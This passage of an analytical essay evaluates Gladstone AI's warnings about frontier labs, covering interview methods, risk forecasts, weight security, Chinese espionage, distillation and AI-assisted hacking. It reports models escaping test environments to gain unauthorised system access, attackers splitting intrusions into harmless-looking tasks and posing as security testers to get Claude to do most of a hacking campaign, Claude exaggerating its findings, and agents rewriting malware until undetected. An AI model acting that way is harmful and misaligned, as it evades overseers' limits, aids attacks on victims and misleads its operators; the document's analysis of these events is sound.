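If few employees held such views, the chance of meeting at least three who did would be about 76% among 200 employees but only 8% among 50. If half held them, Gladstone would almost certainly have met three in either case. A reader who began with even odds that alarm was widespread should therefore move to 57% if Gladstone met 200 lab employees, and to 93% if it met 50. Three worried employees are stronger evidence of widespread alarm in a smaller group, but Gladstone has not disclosed how many lab employees it met.

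Gladstone AI did not choose its interviewees at random. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. That service is valuable, but it attracts the people who are most concerned. Edouard Harris wrote that many researchers "came forward" on condition of anonymity, and that he and his colleagues had begun with "concerns, but no preconceptions". The brothers had left their own company over these concerns, so worried employees would have expected a sympathetic hearing and had more reason than contented ones to seek them out.

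The wording of the questions matters too. According to GZERO, Gladstone asked people what risks kept them up at night. If that was the actual question, even a fairly relaxed employee would have answered with a worry. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study conducted over almost the same months, is more open about its method. It lists its questions and acknowledges that they changed as the interviews went on. One of them was what people had done "to prevent the catastrophe" in a future that turned out well. Because the question is published, readers can see that it assumes the danger is real and allow for that.

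Publishing a method takes little effort, and leaving it out can hurt even careful work. AI Impacts runs large surveys of AI researchers, and in its *FAQ* the survey's leader suggests that people underrated the survey's rigour partly because the 2022 write-up described the method too briefly.

### What anonymity can excuse

Gladstone has a good answer to part of this criticism. Employees who publicly attack their employer may be fired, and Harris told TIME that many of his sources expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle. Without promising anonymity, Gladstone would have heard much less. It was also writing a policy document, not a survey, and a safety inspector would act on one worker's report that a factory had disabled its alarms without first finding out how many others agreed.

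This justifies withholding names, and probably companies as well, since a lab might recognise a source from a small detail. But the report could have included its interview questions and totals without exposing anyone, such as the number of lab employees consulted and the share who thought their company was unprepared.

The inspector's reasoning also supports some of the plan's recommendations better than others. An anonymous tip is a good reason to investigate, and the plan's AI Observatory and interim safeguards would have given officials a way to do so. A legal ban on larger training runs needs stronger evidence, because it would restrict every company, including any that had been careful.

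### A forecast for 2024

In December 2023, Gladstone AI asked what Edouard Harris called "a handful" of frontier researchers to estimate the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and no such catastrophe occurred that year. These numbers look more exact than the anecdotes.

That is less of an embarrassment than it may seem. Take a reader who thought it equally likely that the true risk had been 20% and that it had been zero. A year without a catastrophe had an 80% chance of happening under the first view and was certain under the second. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new confidence in the 20% view is

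(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

A reader evenly split between a 20% annual risk and zero risk would be 56% confident in zero after one year without an incident. If the choice were between 4% and zero, confidence in the 4% figure would fall only from 50% to 49%. Assuming the annual risk stayed constant, it would take ten years without an incident for confidence in the 20% figure to fall below 10%, and more than fifty for the 4% figure.

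Edouard Harris made a similar point to TIME, saying that people at the frontier compared their work to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to try again. One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17%, which is within the researchers' range. He was right that a good outcome proves little. But for the same reason, a government could not have waited to see whether the forecasters were any good. It needed some other reason to trust them, and it had very little, because the forecasts came from a handful of unnamed people.

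It is also unclear what they were forecasting. In Harris's published summary, the question was about the chance of ending up "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome during 2024. Such a path could lead to catastrophe years later, so the lack of one in 2024 doesn't show whether the forecasts were right. Mowshowitz, discussing the version in the report, wondered whether an AI campaign that swung an election would count as having "global and irreversible" effects. He would have put himself near the low end of the range if the threshold was a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, but would have called the same numbers crazy as estimates of human extinction in a single year.

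Larger groups seem to have given lower figures. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Those figures were not for a single year. In a study described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is roughly 3% or 4% a year, about the same as the most optimistic answer Gladstone received, even though the systems of 2026 are far more capable. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that Gladstone interviewed some of the field's more worried members.

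Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that within a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such percentages should therefore not be read as if they came from accident records.

### Money and motives

The brothers say that they took no venture capital and no money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Jeremie told VentureBeat that they founded Gladstone because the government needed technical advice from people independent of both big technology companies and ideological groups. Mowshowitz, who knows the effective altruists well, wrote that they had not funded Gladstone and had no links to it. These statements contradict the common accusation that a few wealthy donors were behind every warning about AI.

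Gladstone had a commercial interest. The four-person company sold AI courses to the government and recommended that the government invest heavily in AI training, and alarmed officials are more likely to buy courses. This conflict of interest is real but fairly small. It could explain some of the tone and one recommendation among many, but a ban on training large models would have brought Gladstone no obvious income. The brothers' convictions are a more likely source of bias than their financial interest, since they had been warning officials for more than a year before the State Department paid them to study the subject.

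Another issue is that Mark Beall, who co-wrote the government-funded plan with two others, launched a super PAC on the same subject on 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone published the plan. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. TIME reported that the group, Americans for AI Safety, wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and see a law passed by the end of the year. It hoped to raise millions of dollars and did not disclose who had promised money. Beall had already left Gladstone, and it is not improper to campaign for what one has recommended.

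### What employees have said since

In May 2024, the month of the brothers' first appearance on Rogan's show, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He had co-led the team whose founding announcement the action plan cites. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its existing computing power to this kind of work, and it later replied that the promise covered safety efforts throughout the company. Because Leike spoke under his own name about a specific resource, OpenAI had to answer him, whereas no lab had to answer Gladstone's sources.

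In June, current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for better safety practices and protection for people who raise concerns. In July, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the product was safe, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Steven Adler, who had led safety work there, announced his departure the following January. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today."

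All this evidence makes it very unlikely that Gladstone invented or badly exaggerated what it heard. It is weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because people who resign in protest, like those who confide in Gladstone, are unusually worried. Most of it also concerns one company, OpenAI.

A statement from July 2026 partly meets Mowshowitz's request for numbers. About 1,337 employees of Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the signatories included chief scientists and company founders. So the concern had spread well beyond a few dissidents. But employees could ask for better tools without calling their own labs unprepared, and the number who chose not to sign is unknown.

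On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. This is much closer to what the brothers had described, but it concerns models far beyond anything the labs had in 2023. The employees could therefore be right to worry in 2026 even if Gladstone's sources had worried too early.

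The best support for the complaint about containment comes from the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Both incidents involved the kind of barrier that Gladstone's source had called inadequate more than two years earlier, though neither was the escape of an AGI.

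Outsiders can also check whether a company has said what it would do next time. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, which found that few of the leading labs had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. A lab may have an unpublished plan, but then few people besides its own employees could judge whether it was any good.

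## How exposed AI companies are to Chinese espionage

In the 2024 episode, the brothers told Rogan that a rival state had tried at least once to get the weights of a leading AI model. They said staff at one frontier lab joked that their lab was the rival country's top AI lab because that country's spies could see all their work. The brothers also complained that companies releasing open-weight models were giving China finished work.

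A year later they went much further, claiming that China was successfully spying on every leading American lab. They also described how the United States might build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under the kind of security it gives nuclear weapons.

Public evidence supports the brothers' view that the labs are poorly defended against a determined state, and a court case shows that valuable know-how has left at least one American company. But no theft of a leading model's weights has yet been publicly confirmed. The best-documented way for Chinese companies to copy American models is distillation, which the brothers' second report barely discusses.

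### Why weights are worth stealing and poorly guarded

Copying an AI model costs far less than training one. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that stole a new model would skip the training run and the failed experiments before it, and could strip out the safeguards. It would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

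The brothers' argument about competition applies especially well to security, because the company pays for the protection while much of the loss from a theft falls on everyone else. The company keeps its own copy of the model after a theft, and may never learn that someone copied it. Suppose a security programme costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the programme saves it $100 million on average, so it isn't worth buying. If the theft would also do $5 billion of damage to the country, the programme is worth $1.1 billion to the company and the country combined.

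*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the company's leaders made roughly this calculation. He guessed that they expected the government to punish them lightly at most for poor security, but expected to lose their power if they fell behind in the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

### Four ways for China to get American AI

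| Route | What the taker gets | Would better security at the labs stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A complete working model | Yes, if it is good enough |
| Stolen know-how | Methods for training models or designing chips and data centres | Partly, since experts carry much of it in their heads |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills, learned from its answers | Only by watching what customers do |
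| Free download | A complete open-weight model, usually legally | No |

The Harris brothers were right in 2024 that free downloads gave China useful American AI. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta objected that its terms forbade this, but it could not stop them. A ban on American releases would deprive China of much less now, because the best open models are Chinese.

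### The second investigation

The brothers spent twelve months on the new report, which they published in April 2025. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, lab researchers and executives, former government hackers, and companies that build data centres. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former members of elite military units. They blacked out many passages of the report and randomised the length of the gaps so nobody could guess the missing words.

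As with the action plan, Harris and Harris don't publish their questions or the number of people who agreed with each claim. The redactions are reasonable where they hide instructions for an attack, but they also hide much of the evidence. The tour is an improvement because the brothers could watch experts examine a real building.

Their account of what they had learned in the earlier investigation also changed. In 2024 they spoke of at least one attempt to steal a model's weights. In the 2025 report, they wrote that lab insiders had told them during that same investigation that states were "regularly" stealing leading weights. This is a much stronger claim, since it describes repeated thefts rather than at least one attempt. The brothers may have felt free to reveal more by then, but they don't explain the difference. One of the news stories they link to on the same page is about a break-in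 at OpenAI in which, according to published accounts, the intruder took no weights.

### Data centres and Chinese parts

On the tour, a former special forces operator thought he could destroy a key component of the data centre, which was worth about $2 billion, for under $20,000 if he had the parts. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year. Harris and Harris say that protection costing a few hundred thousand dollars would defeat the attack.

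The repair estimate is fairly convincing because it came from the person responsible for the building, who had no obvious reason to make it look fragile. But destroying a data centre would not give China a model. The brothers connect sabotage to theft by arguing that a lab that lost its best-protected site would have to move its work somewhere easier to steal from. That could happen in an open conflict, though physically attacking a site on American soil is far riskier for China than secretly copying a model.

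The brothers also worry about equipment that data centres already use. They write that most transformer substations contain Chinese components and that some data centre parts have no supplier outside China. Their best example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power. It keeps working when the server is off and has access beneath the operating system. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips, so someone who tampered with them could reach many AI servers at once. The brothers reasonably expect China to target ASPEED, but they offer no evidence that China has succeeded.

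Even an AI chip made in Arizona usually had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. A planned American packaging plant would not open until 2028, and would handle only about a tenth of the volume that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was aiming for. Published figures make this dependence clear, and a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips without any spying.

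Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. As evidence that China had committed itself to the race, the brothers cite a $275 billion investment in AI infrastructure. The sum was one trillion yuan, or about $137 billion at the exchange rate, and they doubled it to adjust for lower Chinese prices. That adjustment suits wages and concrete better than advanced chips. The investment was also a pledge by Bank of China, a state-owned commercial lender, to finance AI companies over five years. Citing anonymous former counterintelligence and special operations staff, the brothers also report that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to delay data centres through lawsuits. This testimony is weak support for their recommendation to limit such lawsuits.

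### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Researchers told the brothers that a single idea could let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A tenfold gain equals about 15 months of ordinary progress at the sixfold yearly rate. Losing such an idea would be serious, and securing the model's weights would not prevent it.

The brothers' example is three techniques in DeepSeek-V3, which they credit with making its training more than ten times as efficient. But Chinese engineers published those techniques, and Americans were free to copy them. Know-how of this kind often spreads or gets reinvented within months, so stealing it saves time but doesn't necessarily decide who wins.

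A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence told the Harris brothers that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs. The brothers conclude that the United States should assume China knows every algorithmic secret American labs have. This is ordinary good practice for planning, because security teams do better when they suppose an intruder is already inside, but the brothers don't give enough evidence to establish it as fact. They concede in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets.

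Their most specific allegation came from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said that security staff and managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. If he was right, a spy working at OpenAI could have stolen the model, though his account doesn't show that this happened.

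### From licensing to a national project

The action plan would have restrained the labs, but the second report would protect them and help them build faster. It proposes no licensing agency or legal cap on training compute. It considers how the government might run a superintelligence project with private companies, probably under the Department of Energy, with investors paying for the models and taxpayers paying for security, control and oversight.

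Others had already proposed the idea. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted by the Middle East Institute (MEI) in Washington. In its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programmes on the same model. During the research for the action plan, a lab employee had taken Jeremie aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier research. In 2025 the brothers still did not recommend nationalisation. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day.

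Many of the brothers' recommendations would make sense even without a national project. They want intelligence agencies to brief the labs on threats, the National Security Agency to help with the labs' cybersecurity, and former special operators to test new buildings at the design stage. They also want American-made replacements for the most exposed parts. Researchers would get legal protection for reporting problems and a way to contact the government directly, because the brothers kept hearing that the labs' policy teams filtered what officials learned.

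The more drastic proposals concern China. The 2024 report had proposed an international agency to check that countries obeyed common limits. The brothers now wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They still hoped that tamper-proof monitoring on chips might one day make a treaty possible, but thought it was years away. In the meantime, they wanted the United States to delay Chinese progress, including through offensive operations, and to replace blacklists of Chinese chip buyers with short lists of approved ones.

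The brothers argued that a long American lead would help with every danger they feared, including loss of control, because it would give researchers time to learn how to control the systems. But they admitted that superintelligence might be uncontrollable, and that pressing ahead without the necessary tools could make matters worse. Twelve current or former lab researchers typically told them that the chance of losing control of it was between 10% and 80%. If the true figure is anywhere near the top of that range, the case for a race is very weak, however well the United States guards its data centres. The brothers also write that one benefit of better intelligence on China is that America could then choose not to build superintelligence.

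A month before the report came out, Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the sabotage it was supposed to prevent, because China could detect the project and would act before it lost the race. The brothers consulted Hendrycks and agreed that nobody could hide a project that used so much electricity, but replied that private labs were already provoking China by claiming to be close to a superweapon. That is partly true, but a government that announces a race and sabotages its rival's labs is much more provocative than a company that states ambitious goals.

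Other critics rejected the premise. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argued, about the industry in general, that companies constantly claim AGI is months away to help them raise money, and that this gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability". The brothers' urgency did depend on what lab insiders told them, including a belief that AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. Models' progress at programming since then suggests that the insiders were closer to the truth than their critics. But the critics had the better argument about inevitability, because being right about software doesn't make a race inevitable.

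### The bug in the ambassador's wall

The brothers discussed the report on episode #2311 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, released on 25 April 2025. They told Rogan that China was successfully spying on every top lab, "based on everything we've seen". The written report qualifies this claim with "almost certainly", which the brothers didn't say at that point in the episode.

To show how far a state will go to spy, they told a story from 1945. Soviet children gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States, and he hung it on his wall. The seal contained a listening device with no power supply of its own. Soviet agents in a van outside aimed microwaves at it, and the reflected signal carried the sound of the room. When staff announced that they were about to search for bugs, the agents heard them and switched the beam off. The Americans found the device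 seven years later, after a British radio operator happened to pick up the ambassador's voice.

The story is true apart from small details, such as the room, which was in the ambassador's residence. A clean inspection may only mean that the inspectors were looking for the wrong kind of device, so there is good reason to distrust an AI lab that says it has found no spies. But this doesn't establish that the spies are there, and if finding nothing always counted as a sign of a clever enemy, no lab could ever prove itself secure.

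The brothers concluded that defenses alone would fail and that America had to go "on offense from the beginning". They compared untested cyber weapons to learning jiu-jitsu from books, and said that adversaries who suffer no consequences will keep pushing. Deterrence often does work this way, but it depends on knowing who did what, because a government that retaliates on poor evidence could start the conflict it wanted to deter. Some of the brothers' examples rested on poor evidence. They described Havana syndrome, the unexplained illness among American diplomats, as an enemy attack on people's brains, when most American intelligence agencies had judged that very unlikely. They also suggested that an adversary had knocked out emergency phone lines in four states. They appear to have meant the outages of April 2024, which the telecoms company Lumen blamed on workers who damaged a cable while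 installing a light pole.

They also told Rogan about a data centre security specialist and adviser to frontier labs who had read the report and thought they had interviewed the wrong people. She doubted that special forces soldiers knew much about the subject. The brothers made fun of her, then conceded that every group had some of the relevant knowledge. Soldiers are the right people to ask about physical attacks such as blowing up a transformer. Her objection is stronger for the theft of weights, which is mainly a problem of networks and employees, although the brothers had also spoken to former state hackers.

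### RAND's five levels

The research organisation RAND published a more systematic assessment, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels, each matched to a type of attacker. A lab reaches a level when it can probably stop that type of attacker from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
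|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal insider | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency that gives the theft its highest priority | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

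The scale explains why a company can have excellent commercial security and still be easy for a state to break into. To reach SL5, a lab would have to store its weights on a completely isolated network, inspect devices constantly and verify key hardware. Nevo and colleagues thought this was not yet possible and that companies would need help from the national security community.

This supports the Harris brothers' central complaint about readiness. They built on RAND's security levels and argued that superintelligence would need SL5. An expert who works with the labs told them that the next generation of models might already warrant SL4, which would take at least a year and a half to put in place, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. The brothers also found the study incomplete because it covers the theft of model weights but not sabotage. They warned that the line between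 SL3 and SL4 is less clear than it looks, because criminals often have state training or backing.

### Known thefts and break-ins

The clearest proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential material into the notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded it to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages on the design of Google's AI chips and on the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile he was secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

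The case shows that one employee using simple methods could take extremely valuable know-how from a company with some of the best commercial security in the world. The theft involved no model weights. Ding seems to have acted largely for his own advancement, although he told a Chinese talent programme that he wanted to help the country build computing power to match the best abroad.

The break-in at OpenAI is evidence of weak security and of the company's reluctance to report it, but not of Chinese theft. According to The New York Times, a hacker got into an internal discussion forum early in 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' conversations, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign government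 ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking, and he then wrote an influential essay predicting a national AI project.

Some of the cases that Harris and Harris cite involve China more directly. In one, a Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. OpenAI, which uses a different name for the group, says its filters stopped the emails from reaching corporate inboxes. The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 is more worrying. Chinese state hackers used the key to read American officials' email, and a government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres. If such hackers could get that far into Microsoft's systems, it would be rash to assume that they couldn't reach model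 weights stored in its cloud.

### What the labs have changed

The brothers acknowledged in 2025 that most labs had improved their security somewhat since the action plan. Anthropic and OpenAI then made bigger changes. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than a hundred new controls with Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access to the weights. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had begun using fingerprint scans, kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, and restricted who could discuss sensitive projects.

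Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A simple formula shows why this is useful. If a model has N weights of b bytes each and a thief can send out r bits a second, the theft takes

T = 8 × N × b / r seconds.

Stealing GPT-3's weights would take about 47 minutes over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, 32 days at a million, and 89 years at a thousand. Slowing the connection gives defenders time to notice the theft.

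The same arithmetic applies to one of the brothers' more exotic warnings, that spies might read weights from the faint radio waves, sounds or vibrations that computers give off. The brothers saw a demonstration in which someone worked out the structure of a small model from its electricity use alone. Recovering every weight of a large model would be far harder, and they claim only that it is plausible. A spy would do better to use such a signal to capture a short password or encryption key, then take the weights some other way.

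These measures fall short of SL5. More than a year after the action plan, Anthropic, one of the most security-conscious labs, said that its new standard was aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded states that target the company specifically, the attackers the brothers feared most.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only accounts, not spies or stolen files. American labs forbid distillation in their terms of service and don't offer accounts in China, so the companies that do it generally have to use false identities or resellers.

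OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, though it didn't publish the evidence. In February 2026 the company told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still doing so and had found new ways to disguise it. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions concentrated on Claude's best skills, such as coding and using software tools.

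These accusations come from competitors, who have a commercial interest in describing Chinese success as copying. But Anthropic can see its own traffic, and its figures are specific enough to be credible. If each exchange contained a thousand tokens, all 16 million would come to about 16 billion tokens, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. This suggests that distillation can cheaply improve a capable model and teach it particular skills, but can't replace the original training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges can hardly explain how capable its models are.

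An underground data centre guarded by soldiers would not stop someone from copying a model by training another on its answers, as long as the company kept selling those answers to the public. The defences are mostly routine, such as checking who customers are and looking for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions. A lab could also keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

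### Where are the stolen weights?

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why no stolen frontier weights had surfaced if the labs' security was as bad as their employees said. As far as is publicly known, none had surfaced by December 2026. Ding took documents rather than weights, the OpenAI hacker took conversations, and the distillers took models' answers.

The lack of a public leak from the leading labs' closed models is stronger evidence about thieves who would reveal a theft than about those who would keep it secret. A criminal would demand a ransom or sell copies, and an activist would post the file online. Such leaks become public quickly. When Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, someone posted them online within about a week. If any competent criminal could have stolen the leading labs' closed models for years, at least one model would very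 probably have appeared by now. The labs are therefore probably better defended against ordinary attackers than the wilder stories suggest.

A state intelligence agency would instead run the weights on its own machines, study them and keep the theft secret, because revealing it would prompt the victim to fix the vulnerability. The Soviet Union listened to the ambassador for seven years without giving itself away. We would expect roughly the same silence whether or not China had successfully stolen weights, so the silence barely helps to decide which is true.

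How Chinese models perform might be better evidence. Harris and Harris write that until the labs are secure, America has "no lead for us to lose". If China had been getting every model and every secret since 2023, its companies should have had little need to spend money distilling Claude by sending it millions of disguised questions. The companies may not have received what the spies took, and a shortage of chips would hold them back even if they had. Still, the scale of the distillation is a modest reason to doubt that Chinese companies had the weights.

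### Chinese-born researchers

Harris and Harris report that China's Ministry of State Security pressures ethnic Chinese abroad, including some American citizens, by threatening their relatives' careers, medical care or freedom. One former official told them about a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory that terrified Chinese students because they could not make a compulsory check-in. The story had passed through at least two people before it reached the brothers, but it fits a pattern of intimidation that human rights groups have documented.

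The labs can't easily do without these employees. A senior researcher told the brothers that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. The brothers call Chinese researchers invaluable and want a faster way to vet and hire foreign talent. They also want close monitoring of staff and an executive order that would let labs dismiss people over background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

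Even careful screening would mostly flag innocent people. If five of 1,000 Chinese-born employees at a group of labs passed on secrets, a check that caught 80% of informants and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag four informants and about fifty loyal employees. If the labs were protected from lawsuits, they could dismiss all of them.

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, brought weak cases against academics, and ended the programme in 2022 after complaints of bias. In a survey of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and about six in ten had thought of leaving the country. An AI researcher who leaves for Shanghai brings China years of know-how without any espionage. In the 1950s, American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian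 Xuesen of being a communist, revoked his security clearance and eventually let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

Some of the best protections don't require anyone to guess who is loyal. A lab can limit the number of people with access to weights, require two of them to approve a transfer, and investigate unusual copying by anyone. It can also give employees a confidential way to report threats against their families. Ding spent almost a year copying confidential pages into a personal account, and an alarm for that kind of copying would have worked regardless of where he was born.

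## Whether the warnings about weaponization have held up

The brothers worried about stolen models mainly because of what a thief could do with them. The full action plan, as quoted by TIME, warned that advanced systems might help design catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks and "even execute" them. Harris and colleagues wrote of both "WMD-like" risks and "WMD-enabling" ones, in which AI helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. On Rogan's show, the brothers concentrated on mass manipulation through social media, automated hacking, and early signs that models could help with biological weapons.

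By December 2026 the warning about hacking had largely come true. AI had made propaganda far cheaper to produce, but most of it still had few readers. Small drone swarms were in use, though language models had little to do with them. No known attack had tested the warning about biology. Nothing so far supports the comparison with weapons of mass destruction.

### Why useful and harmful abilities grow together

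The brothers argued that a developer can't make a model much more useful without making it more dangerous. To program well, a model must be able to find mistakes in code, and that ability helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. The same goes for a model that writes persuasively or understands viruses. A company that trains a better general assistant therefore gets the harmful abilities too, whether or not it wants them.

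Anthropic has used the same reasoning to defend its business. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company argued for continuing to release models that hackers can exploit because the abilities the hackers used also make Claude valuable to the people defending against them.

The argument is sound about ability, but harm doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. A hacker does nearly all his work on a computer, so a model can take over most of it. A propagandist needs an audience as well as text, and someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These differences explain much of what has happened since 2024. Developers can also block harmful requests while allowing similar harmless ones, but only on models they control and only when they can tell the two apart.

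### Hacking

In September 2025, eighteen months after the action plan came out, Anthropic caught a group using Claude to do most of the work of hacking into organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group, which had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

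The attackers had written a program that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in theory supervise 24 such sequences at once.

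In practice the operators had to check more than that, because Claude exaggerated. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, gave another reason for doubt at the time, citing a Google paper which had found that existing AI attack tools were still being tested and were not very successful.

Those doubts were reasonable in 2025 but look dated now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies who targeted ministries and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and elsewhere had AI agents check whether security software detected their malware. If it did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing ways to detect their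 tools, which forced them to build new ones, but this group had largely automated that work.

Criminals did much the same with fewer resources. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A politically motivated hacker working alone got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic had also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differed from the rest in how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than in technical skill.

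Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company has some interest in making both its model and its investigators look impressive. But the British government has reported the same trend. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase sharply since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such package, Artex, reportedly played a part in an incident at the European Commission.

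The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those a typical attacker could already obtain. Anthropic also found familiar methods in every case, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and devices whose owners hadn't installed updates, though the cost of the attacks had changed.

A simple condition shows why this matters. An attack is worth a criminal's time if

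p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what he can steal or extort, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm would pay $100,000 and he has a 5% chance of getting it, so that an attempt earns $5,000 on average. If the attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour, he leaves the firm alone. If AI agents can do it for $500, he attacks, and then does the same to the next thousand firms. Cheaper attacks lead to a great many more ordinary crimes, which is roughly what the NCSC has observed. They don't necessarily lead to a single catastrophic one.

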